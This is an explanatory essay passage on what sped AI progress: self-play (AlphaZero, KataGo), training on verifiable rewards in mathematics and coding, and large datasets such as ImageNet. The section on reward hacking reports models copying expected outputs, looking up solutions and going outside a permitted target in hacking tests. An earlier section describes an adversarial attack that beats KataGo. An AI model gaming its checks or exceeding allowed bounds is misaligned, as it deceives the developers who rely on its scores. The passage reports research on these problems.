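1. The network takes a position and produces p, a probability for each legal move, and v, an estimate of the final result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
2. A Monte Carlo tree search guided by p and v runs 800 simulations from that position. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
3. The program draws a move at random in proportion to π, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
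4. The program stores every position with its π and with z as seen by the player to move.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The updated network then plays the next games.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the legal moves. In an invented example, the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search spends 200 simulations on A, 560 on B and 40 on C. That makes π 25%, 70% and 5%, so training raises the network's probability for B, mostly at A's expense. If the network rated the position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, and training lowers the rating.

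The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network picks by itself. The network then learns to pick those moves without searching, which makes the next search stronger.

The rules determine the result of every game, so self-play can produce as many labelled positions as compute allows. It also keeps the games at the right level of difficulty, because the opponent is as strong as the learner. When two players are equal and draws are impossible, the result of a game carries one bit of information. If one player wins 99% of the time, the result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, so a beginner would learn little from the results of games against a champion.

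### Backgammon, chess and Go

Self-play had already produced a very strong backgammon program in the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the program, a neural network trained to estimate the outcome of a game from any position. After each move, training adjusted the network's earlier estimates towards its latest one. If the network gave a player a 60% chance of winning and then 70% a move later, training raised the first estimate. At the end of the game, training used the actual result instead of a new estimate.

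Tesauro had trained an earlier neural network, Neurogammon, on expert games. With only the raw board as input, the self-taught network matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. It did much better when he added Neurogammon's hand-designed features. The first version lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie.

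Backgammon is one of the clearest cases of self-play helping AI cross the human skill range faster. The best program of the 1970s played at about a strong intermediate level, and so did Neurogammon in 1989. By 1995, TD-Gammon had nearly caught up with the best humans. It needed 1.5 million games of self-play, according to MIT course notes titled *TD-Gammon*, and Tech Monitor reported that it ran on an ordinary IBM workstation.

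Go took far more computing. AlphaGo Zero, the program before AlphaZero, learned only from self-play (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Facebook then built its own version of AlphaZero, which won all 20 games against four leading professionals (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*). *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program of the same kind that needed much less computing.

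| Program | Game | Self-play games | Training time | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 64 graphics processors to update the network; self-play hardware undisclosed |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million | 40 days | self-play hardware undisclosed |
| AlphaZero | chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 newer ones to update the network |
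| AlphaZero | shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | same |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | 34 hours | same |
| ELF OpenGo | Go | 20 million | 16 days | 2,000 graphics processors for self-play, 8 to update the network |
| KataGo | Go | 4.2 million | 19 days | up to 28 graphics processors |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. By then it was three sevenths of the way through its training and had played roughly 19 million games against itself. That is about 50 times the 365,000 games a person would play at 20 a day for 50 years.

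AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, but it also had a better network. In tests on a fixed set of games, a newer network design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Silver and colleagues tested self-play more fairly by training a second network of the same design on human games. This network was stronger at first and always better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player became stronger within 24 hours.

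Learning without human games came too late to speed up AI's crossing of the human skill range in chess or Go. Chess programs passed Kasparov's rating in 2006. Go programs had passed the best humans by January 2017, when AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and improved through self-play, won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. Nine months later, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

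### How KataGo cut the cost

KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 GPU-years of computation, compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both programs examined 1,600 positions per move. Wu removed one technique at a time in shorter training runs to find out where the fifty-fold reduction in computation came from.

| Technique | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|
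| Predicting who will own each point and the final score | 1.65 times |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Features and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55 times |
| Varying the length of the searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try more moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 times |

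Two of these techniques make better use of the game's result. A game of Go lasts hundreds of moves and yields only one win or loss, which doesn't reveal which part of the board the network misjudged. Having the network predict the owner of each of the 361 points reveals where its errors are. Varying the length of the searches solves another problem. The network needs many finished games to learn to judge who is winning, but long searches to learn good moves. KataGo therefore searched at length on a quarter of its turns and played the others quickly.

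The factors multiply to about 9, which leaves a factor of more than 5 to explain. Wu thought the short runs understated the gains and that some of the rest came from differences in implementation. The Go-specific techniques account for a factor of about 2.6 within the 9, and they might not help elsewhere. Even a general technique can need adjusting. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the best division of compute may differ between chess and Go.

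### Where the conditions weaken

The AlphaZero method has four requirements:

- exact rules, so that the search explores positions that could really occur;
- fast, repeatable play, so that millions of games are affordable;
- a clear result for every game;
- an opponent of similar strength, whose play also prepares the learner for other opponents.

StarCraft has exact rules and clear results, but practice against one opponent is poor preparation for others. One strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, so a program that trains only against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar first on human games, then against a league of opponents that included earlier versions and programs trained only to find its weaknesses. The version that only imitated human games already ranked above 84% of players.

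OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. A match takes most of an hour and thousands of decisions, so the final result is weak evidence of whether any one decision was good. The designers therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps such as collecting gold. OpenAI reported that the system played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. Even then, players could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

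In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and need allies to win. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent to play a version without conversation, using no human games. It learned a style of play that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. With seven players there is no such guarantee, because success depends on what the others expect. Cicero, a later Facebook agent that negotiated in English, learned from human games and conversations. In an online league, it ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

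Robots lack an exact simulator because friction, worn parts and slow sensors make the real world behave differently from the model. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, varying the simulated physics so that the hand could handle unexpected conditions. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, the real hand solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time. Tesauro had foreseen this difficulty with simulation in 1995, and also noted that a program learning to trade may have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from, whereas a game can supply unlimited new positions.

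### Why draughts and chess still took decades

Draughts and chess meet all four requirements. Programmers could write their rules into a computer in the 1950s, and Arthur Samuel's draughts program was already learning by playing against itself. AI still took decades to cross the human skill range in both games. If a perfect simulator were enough for fast progress, these crossings should have been among the fastest.

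Part of the trouble was that a program playing itself at draughts or chess can settle into a few lines of play and learn a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Tesauro says researchers had found such problems in draughts and Go. Backgammon avoids them because the dice keep producing new positions. Dice also make learning easier because a small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, and they help even random games end. *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games* (Matthews, 2006) reports that TD-Gammon's method later had little success in chess and Go. Tesauro had expected such games to need an artificial source of randomness, and AlphaZero uses one, adding noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search.

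Randomness was not enough by itself. Several chess programs learned to judge positions before AlphaZero, with mixed results. NeuroChess won 13% of its games against the conventional program GNU Chess. Meep, which learned through self-play from random starting values, won 13 of 15 games against international masters, and Giraffe reached a similar level in 2015. All of them relied on features people had designed. Neural networks were also slower than hand-written formulas, a serious disadvantage in a search that examined millions of positions.

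Silver and colleagues suggest that the type of search mattered too. Conventional chess search picks the move that leads to the best outcome if both sides play their best, so a single badly misjudged position can decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations of many positions, so errors tend to cancel out. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but chose them much more selectively. It won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest.

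Computing power was another obstacle. AlphaZero's self-play chips could each perform up to 92 trillion simple operations a second, so overtaking Stockfish took at most about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about a trillion a second and would have needed about 200 years to do that many. If KataGo's fifty-fold saving carried over to chess, the time would fall to four years, and reaching Kasparov's level would take less time than overtaking Stockfish. A supercomputer might therefore have reached Kasparov's level with the methods of 2019, but a 1990s PC would have been far too slow.

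Besides a simulator, self-play in chess needed a network that could learn without hand-designed features, a search that worked despite the network's mistakes, a source of variety and enough compute for millions of games. Chess programs crossed the human range without this combination because hand-written formulas worked well once the search was deep enough. These programs also relied on exact rules, but used them to look ahead during a game.

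*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. For future crossings of the human skill range, that generality could matter more than AlphaZero's strength at chess, because programmers might be able to skip the work of designing knowledge by hand for a new game with exact rules. For chess, that work had taken decades.

### What self-play left unlearned

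Superhuman Go programs have a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacking program to exploit KataGo, which by then had used more than 15,000 days of graphics-processor time. The attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played badly by ordinary standards. In its most effective attack, the program lets KataGo form a ring of stones and slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts can learn this attack and use it without a computer.

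The likely reason is that neither side sets this trap in self-play, so the network sees too few examples to learn the defence. An earlier weakness, ladders, also involved long sequences of forced moves. A ladder is a pattern of capture that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, and Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them.

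Attempts to fix this weakness have only partly worked. KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same attack. The programs still beat professionals who play normally, so the crossing in Go stands, but ratings earned against ordinary opponents are little guide to how the programs play in positions those opponents never create.

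### Self-play with language models

Self-play can give language models practice without human examples. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on two-player language games, such as Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker), against copies of themselves. The trained models improved by up to about 10% on reasoning tests unrelated to the games. This gain is useful but modest compared with AlphaZero's rise from random play to beyond the best humans. The models had also learned a great deal from human text before self-play began.

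*SPADE* (2026) explains that self-play is harder to apply to language because rewards are rare and the environment is open-ended, unlike a board game with fixed rules. Nobody can write rules that score every possible essay or piece of advice.

One approach, SPIN, trains a model to tell its own answers from human ones. It needs human examples, and the model has nothing left to learn once its answers are indistinguishable from them. In another, Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model grades its own answers. That removes the limit set by human examples, but a mistake the model can't recognise may get a high grade and become more common.

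Other researchers are creating more games with definite results. *GameSmith* (2026) uses synthesised two-player zero-sum games, and *SPADE* uses synthetic environments that run as computer programs. More games would provide more practice, but the skills needed to win them may not be useful for anything else.

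## Does automatic checking of answers speed progress outside games?

Mathematics and programming also offer definite results, because a computer can compare an answer with the known one or run code to see whether it works. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward, and a language model learns from it much as a Go program learns from a win or loss.

### Eight answers to one problem

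Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, with its working. It picks words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward r, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group by computing an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
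4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps that keep the model close to its earlier version.

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 47, because 33 are divisible by 3, 20 by 5 and 6 by both. The model writes eight answers. Two reach 47, and most of the others give 53 because the six numbers divisible by both are counted twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. After the update, the model is more likely to subtract the six numbers. But the program checks only the final number, so a faulty argument that happens to end in 47 also gets +1.73.

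If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such training tasks for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026). Several wanted the model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

### DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied this method to a pretrained language model without first fine-tuning it on solutions written by people. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Programs compared its mathematical answers with the known ones and ran its code against test cases.

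The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a number. Its final score was well above the average human entrant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The starting model was the same throughout, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence that the training caused the gain. But part of the gain came from test-time compute. Answers grew longer during training, and accuracy jumped when the developers doubled the maximum length at step 8,200.

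R1-Zero improved mainly where programs could check its work. It also did well in coding contests and on graduate-level science questions, but it remained limited in writing and answering open-ended questions. Its written reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose answers get a stricter check. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, and learns to find them by a method modelled on AlphaZero. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, a language model translated about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements for practice. Even a poor translation could be useful, because Lean can check a proof of the translated statement whether or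 not it matches the original problem.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth, and their combined score matched a silver medallist's. The systems needed several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre España's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), whereas contestants have nine hours.

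### From school sums to research problems

In 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of grade-school math problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes how AI went from there to open research problems in five years, and credits the speed partly to answers that are clearly right or wrong. These markers are too imprecise to date the crossing of the human range exactly, but they suggest it took much closer to the three years AI needed on ImageNet than to the half-century it needed in chess.

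The best-documented recent progress is on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from Epoch AI. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and another program checks that answer.

When this set of 48 private FrontierMath problems launched in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%, or three problems, according to the prediction market Manifold. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19% on the same set and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*). GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

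In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected twelve of the 50 original problems and removed seven. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new set, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its own model scored 97.6% in September. That is 40 of the new set's 41 private problems. Days later, Astra solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated (QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen* (2026)).

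Scores from before and after June 2026 are not strictly comparable. If models could get no credit for any of the 19 flawed problems, the highest possible score on the original set was about 62%. This could explain part of the jump from 38% to 88%, but much less of the rise over the whole period, because the launch score would still be only about 10% with the flawed problems excluded.

Test-time compute, the computation models use while answering, also rose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that from November 2025 the limit on tokens, or pieces of text, was ten times higher because models kept running out.

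OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 OpenAI hadn't seen. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

Unsolved problems remain much harder, even when answers can be checked exactly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each model one attempt and $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the others none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

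Writing a proof that a computer can check is a large task in itself. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean proofs for many of the results. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

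Progress in coding has been less even. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores in OpenAI's table rose from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, but only from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. On Epoch AI's capability indices, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Anthropic's Claude models have mostly been stronger at software than at mathematics. Both fields have automatic checks, so the difference probably reflects what each company chose to work on.

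### New ability or better reliability?

R1-Zero may have improved on the AIME because training taught it to solve problems it could not solve before, or because training made it reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning used lines of reasoning the original model could already produce. The range of problems a model could solve at all often narrowed as training went on. Distillation from a stronger model did add new patterns of reasoning.

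A model can become more accurate and less versatile at once. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the original model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. Given 200 attempts at each problem, though, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 98% chance of solving B, while the trained model would never solve B.

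The training loop makes this plausible, because it can strengthen only answers that the model already produces. But each update also changes what the model produces next. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 reply, claims that training can take a model beyond its original abilities if the problems come in a suitable order. Similarly, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that tasks no attempt passes at first can become learnable after some training on others. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play this way, so reinforcement learning can create ability in principle, but it is less clear whether it usually does so in language models.

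Evidence from FrontierMath is suggestive but unclear. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times, and the share of problems solved at least once levelled off below 50%. All the models tested had together solved 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that repeated runs would bring this to less than 70%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the three easier tiers, so newer models seem to have solved problems that earlier ones could not, as well as solving the same ones more reliably. However, improved pretraining may also have contributed to the gain. Between these results, Epoch AI also found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which may partly explain the earlier ceiling.

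In under an hour, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for about 50 years. The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof short and elementary and thought somebody could have found it in the 1980s (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*). He suspected that people had tried the obvious approach, seen it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations. He expects AI to solve only a small proportion of open problems this way.

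If training mainly makes the pretrained model's existing ability reliable, progress in a field speeds up once and then depends on better pretraining. If training creates new ability, fast progress can continue for as long as developers can supply new problems and compute.

### Cases that do not fit

Chess programs could check the result of every game from the start, but still took half a century to beat the best human players. Training requires a system that sometimes gets the right answer as well as a way to check answers, and language models get this ability from pretraining.

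Some easily checked tasks remain hard for AI. For Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The answers are easy to grade, but the best models scored only about 40%. People can probably do the task in well under half an hour. The obstacle seems to be vision and spatial reasoning.

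AI has also done well where no exact check exists. The blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO* reports that systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, where official judges graded their solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Persuasion is even harder to check against an answer key, yet *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results show AI's level at one date, not how fast it improved. They still count against the idea that AI can pass experts only where a program can mark the answers, although a developer could in principle count donations and train on the totals.

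Developers can replace exact checks with a rubric, a list of written criteria that a second model applies to each answer. Barber and Denain describe this as an ordinary way to grade training tasks, alongside software tests. DeepSeek used a related method to make R1 more helpful, training a grader on 66,000 pairs of answers that another model ranked. DeepSeek did not use this kind of grader for reasoning tasks, and used it for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with more steps the model might learn to raise its score without giving better answers.

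It is hard to say how much slower progress is when a language model grades the answers. On HealthBench Professional, which grades answers about health this way, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the same models scored 83.0% and 97.6%. But the gain on DeepSWE was even smaller than the one on HealthBench Professional, so a single pair of models isn't enough to tell.

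The available data also favours fields where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI notes that reasoning benchmarks have typically been built around answers that are easy to grade, and suggests that future tests could use human judges from fields such as law, journalism and fiction. Without such tests, AI could improve quickly at legal argument and the data would barely show it.

### When the check is wrong

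A model can earn a reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a very hard coding problem are honest but fail, while the sixteenth copies the expected outputs from a file. The copied answer gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a real solution would get. Cheating is therefore most likely to become the model's main approach on the hardest problems, where few honest attempts earn a reward.

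Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of a training task is resistance to reward hacking. One described models that looked up the solution online or read later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Even the proof assistant Lean needs protection from cheating, so Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark uses a proof checker designed to withstand it.

OpenAI has measured a closely related behaviour. It gave models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the permitted target, and recorded how often they went outside it. By the company's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, did so in 48.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test measured how often a model broke the rules to succeed, not how much of its training reward came from cheating.

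Reward hacking doesn't always appear when researchers look for it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another.

Automatic checks can also reject correct answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem and gave credit to five model versions that had solved it. If a grader with the same fault had been used in training, it would have trained a model to avoid correct reasoning.

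Ready-made answers are scarcer outside mathematics, so reliable checks cost money. Barber and Denain say a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and they cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each one. A badly made task can waste that compute.

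## When do large datasets set off fast progress?

Before the recent language models, most machine-learning systems learned from labelled examples, such as a photograph with the word "leopard" attached or a sentence with its translation. The error of such a system usually falls with the number of examples, n, roughly as a power law:

error = e + a × n^(−β)

Here e is the error that no amount of data would remove, a depends on the task and the method, and β sets how much the error falls as the dataset grows.

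Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 20% after training on 100,000 images, with e at 2% and β at 0.3. Training on ten times as many images multiplies the removable 18 points by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5, so the error falls to 11%. The next tenfold increase brings it to 6.5%. With β at 0.1, the first tenfold increase lowers the error only to 16.3%, and halving the removable part takes about 1,000 times as many images.

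Extra compute has similarly diminishing returns, but its supply grows more steadily. Processors get somewhat faster every year, whereas the release of a new dataset can increase the data available to a field many times over in a day.

### More text or a better method?

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested how more data would affect performance on the small language problem of choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right word, so nobody has to label the training examples by hand, yet earlier researchers had used less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion and trained several simple methods on larger and larger portions.

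Accuracy was still rising at a billion words. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper, reports that the worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million. A method that did little more than count neighbouring words was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion, so years of comparisons on small datasets may have favoured the wrong methods.

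More text removed errors slowly, though. With a thousand times as many words, the error rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and "between". If e is zero, β was about 0.16 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second, so each tenfold increase in text removed 31% and 19% of the errors, respectively. Banko and Brill also examined a sample of one method's remaining mistakes after a billion words. In 42% of them, the nearby words were not enough to determine the right choice, so more text would not have helped a method that looked only at nearby words.

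Eight years later, Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that some language tasks had advanced faster than others because more data was available for them. They pointed out that the field's biggest successes, machine translation and speech recognition, were harder than many other tasks. People translate documents and caption broadcasts for a living, and their work leaves behind millions of examples. Nobody marks the grammar of sentences as part of an ordinary job, so researchers had to pay experts to do it.

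Halevy and colleagues also thought many tasks had a threshold at which the data became sufficient. For example, one program removed unwanted objects from photographs by filling the gap with a piece of another photograph. It worked poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions. An error rate that falls smoothly with more data, following a power law, can look like a threshold if people start using a program only once its errors are rare enough.

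### ImageNet in 2012

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wanted a dataset that covered "the entire world of objects". She first considered paying students $10 an hour to find the pictures, but calculated that this would take 90 years. Her team instead collected images from the web and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label them. *It's not about the Algorithm* (2017) recounts that the team presented the dataset, ImageNet, in 2009 as a poster in the corner of a Miami Beach conference centre. ImageNet grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, for training.

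AlexNet won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 graphics cards, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper).

None of the main ingredients was new that year. The contest's training set was two years old, and the graphics card had gone on sale in late 2010. Researchers had trained networks with several layers by the same basic procedure since the 1980s. Krizhevsky and colleagues mostly contributed the combination and the details of the design. They used a simpler artificial neuron, and in a small test a network of these neurons trained six times faster than one with the usual kind. They also used dropout, a recent technique that makes a network less likely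 to memorise its training images. Spreading a larger network over two cards and rescaling the neurons' outputs each lowered the error by 1.2 points.

AlexNet could hardly have worked without ImageNet, but the dataset can't explain its lead over the other teams, which had ImageNet too. Earlier sets of labelled images typically held tens of thousands, and even ImageNet's 1.2 million were too few for a network of AlexNet's size. Krizhevsky and colleagues had to add shifted and mirrored copies of the images to limit memorisation, and they say they would otherwise have needed a much smaller network. As with hardware and software in chess, much of the gain came only from combining the large dataset with the large network.

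Going from 50,000 images to 1.2 million is a 24-fold increase. Chess programs' compute grew 38% a year, and at that rate a 24-fold increase would take ten years.

After 2012, however, the data stopped growing. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) noted with surprise in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that the largest training set in common use had stayed the same size for five years, while networks and graphics processors kept improving. Image classifiers were therefore training on a fixed set of images as they went from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one between 2012 and 2015. ImageNet helps explain why this crossing started when it did, but the speed came from better networks and more compute.

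### Three years after the data, eighteen after the algorithm

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross wrote the 2016 essay for Edge that compared the ages of the algorithms and datasets behind six AI advances. He gives these dates:

| Advance | Year | Algorithm published | Dataset available | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 1984 | 1991 | 10 | 3 |
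| Deep Blue, chess | 1997 | 1983 | 1991 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translation | 2005 | 1988 | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson, Jeopardy! | 2011 | 1991 | 2010 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, images | 2014 | 1989 | 2010 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind, Atari games | 2015 | 1992 | 2013 | 23 | 2 |

The averages are 18.2 years for algorithms and 2.7 for datasets. The dataset is newer than the algorithm in every case. If either were equally likely to be newer, this would happen one time in 64. Chance is therefore a smaller worry than how the cases were chosen and dated.

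All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, while the advances are spread over 21 years, so the later advances almost automatically have longer lags. Eighteen years is therefore not a typical delay between an idea and its success.

Wissner-Gross also dated algorithms from their earliest ancestor and datasets from a recent version. For Watson, he counted from the latest update of documents drawn partly from Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Counting from 2001 raises the average lag for datasets to 4.2 years. Dating GoogLeNet from AlexNet instead of the first convolutional networks lowers the average for algorithms to 14.3 years. Together, the changes cut the ratio between the lags from nearly 7 to about 3.4. The Google translation team used data gathered that same year, so its lag of zero may only mean that collecting the data was part of the project.

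His list omits the word counts that Google released in 2006, taken from a trillion words of web text. No comparable leap in general language ability followed within three years. Hardware could also pass his test, because AlexNet's graphics cards were only about two years old. The list does make it unlikely that the lack of a basic algorithm was holding these fields back. They could have lacked data, faster computers or a better version of the algorithm.

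### Data without labellers

Labeling data by hand is expensive. Banko and Brill estimated that people would need 1.5 million hours to check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection, at a cost of $15 million. A language model avoids this cost because it learns to predict the next word, which the text already contains. In "the cat sat on the mat", the first five words are the input and "mat" is the label. Every page on the web became training data for many skills at once.

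This kind of training needs labelled images, but software can supply the labels. Sun and colleagues used 300 million images that Google had labelled automatically from web pages and users' behaviour, with about 20% of the labels wrong. They trained one network on these images and then on ImageNet, and another on ImageNet alone. The first network used about 250 times as many images, but its ImageNet error, with five guesses per image, was only slightly lower, at 5.3% compared with 6.1%. The gain was larger in finding objects within a picture, where the average score on a standard test rose from 34.3 to 36.7.

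Performance on such tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images, and *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports the same pattern in a study of Instagram pictures. The benefit also depended on the network's depth. In object detection, the larger dataset added 1.87 points for a network with 50 layers and 3 points for one with 152. Sun and colleagues thought their figures understated the value of data, because they had tuned their methods on a million images and stopped training after four of about ten planned passes. Those four passes took two months on 50 graphics processors.

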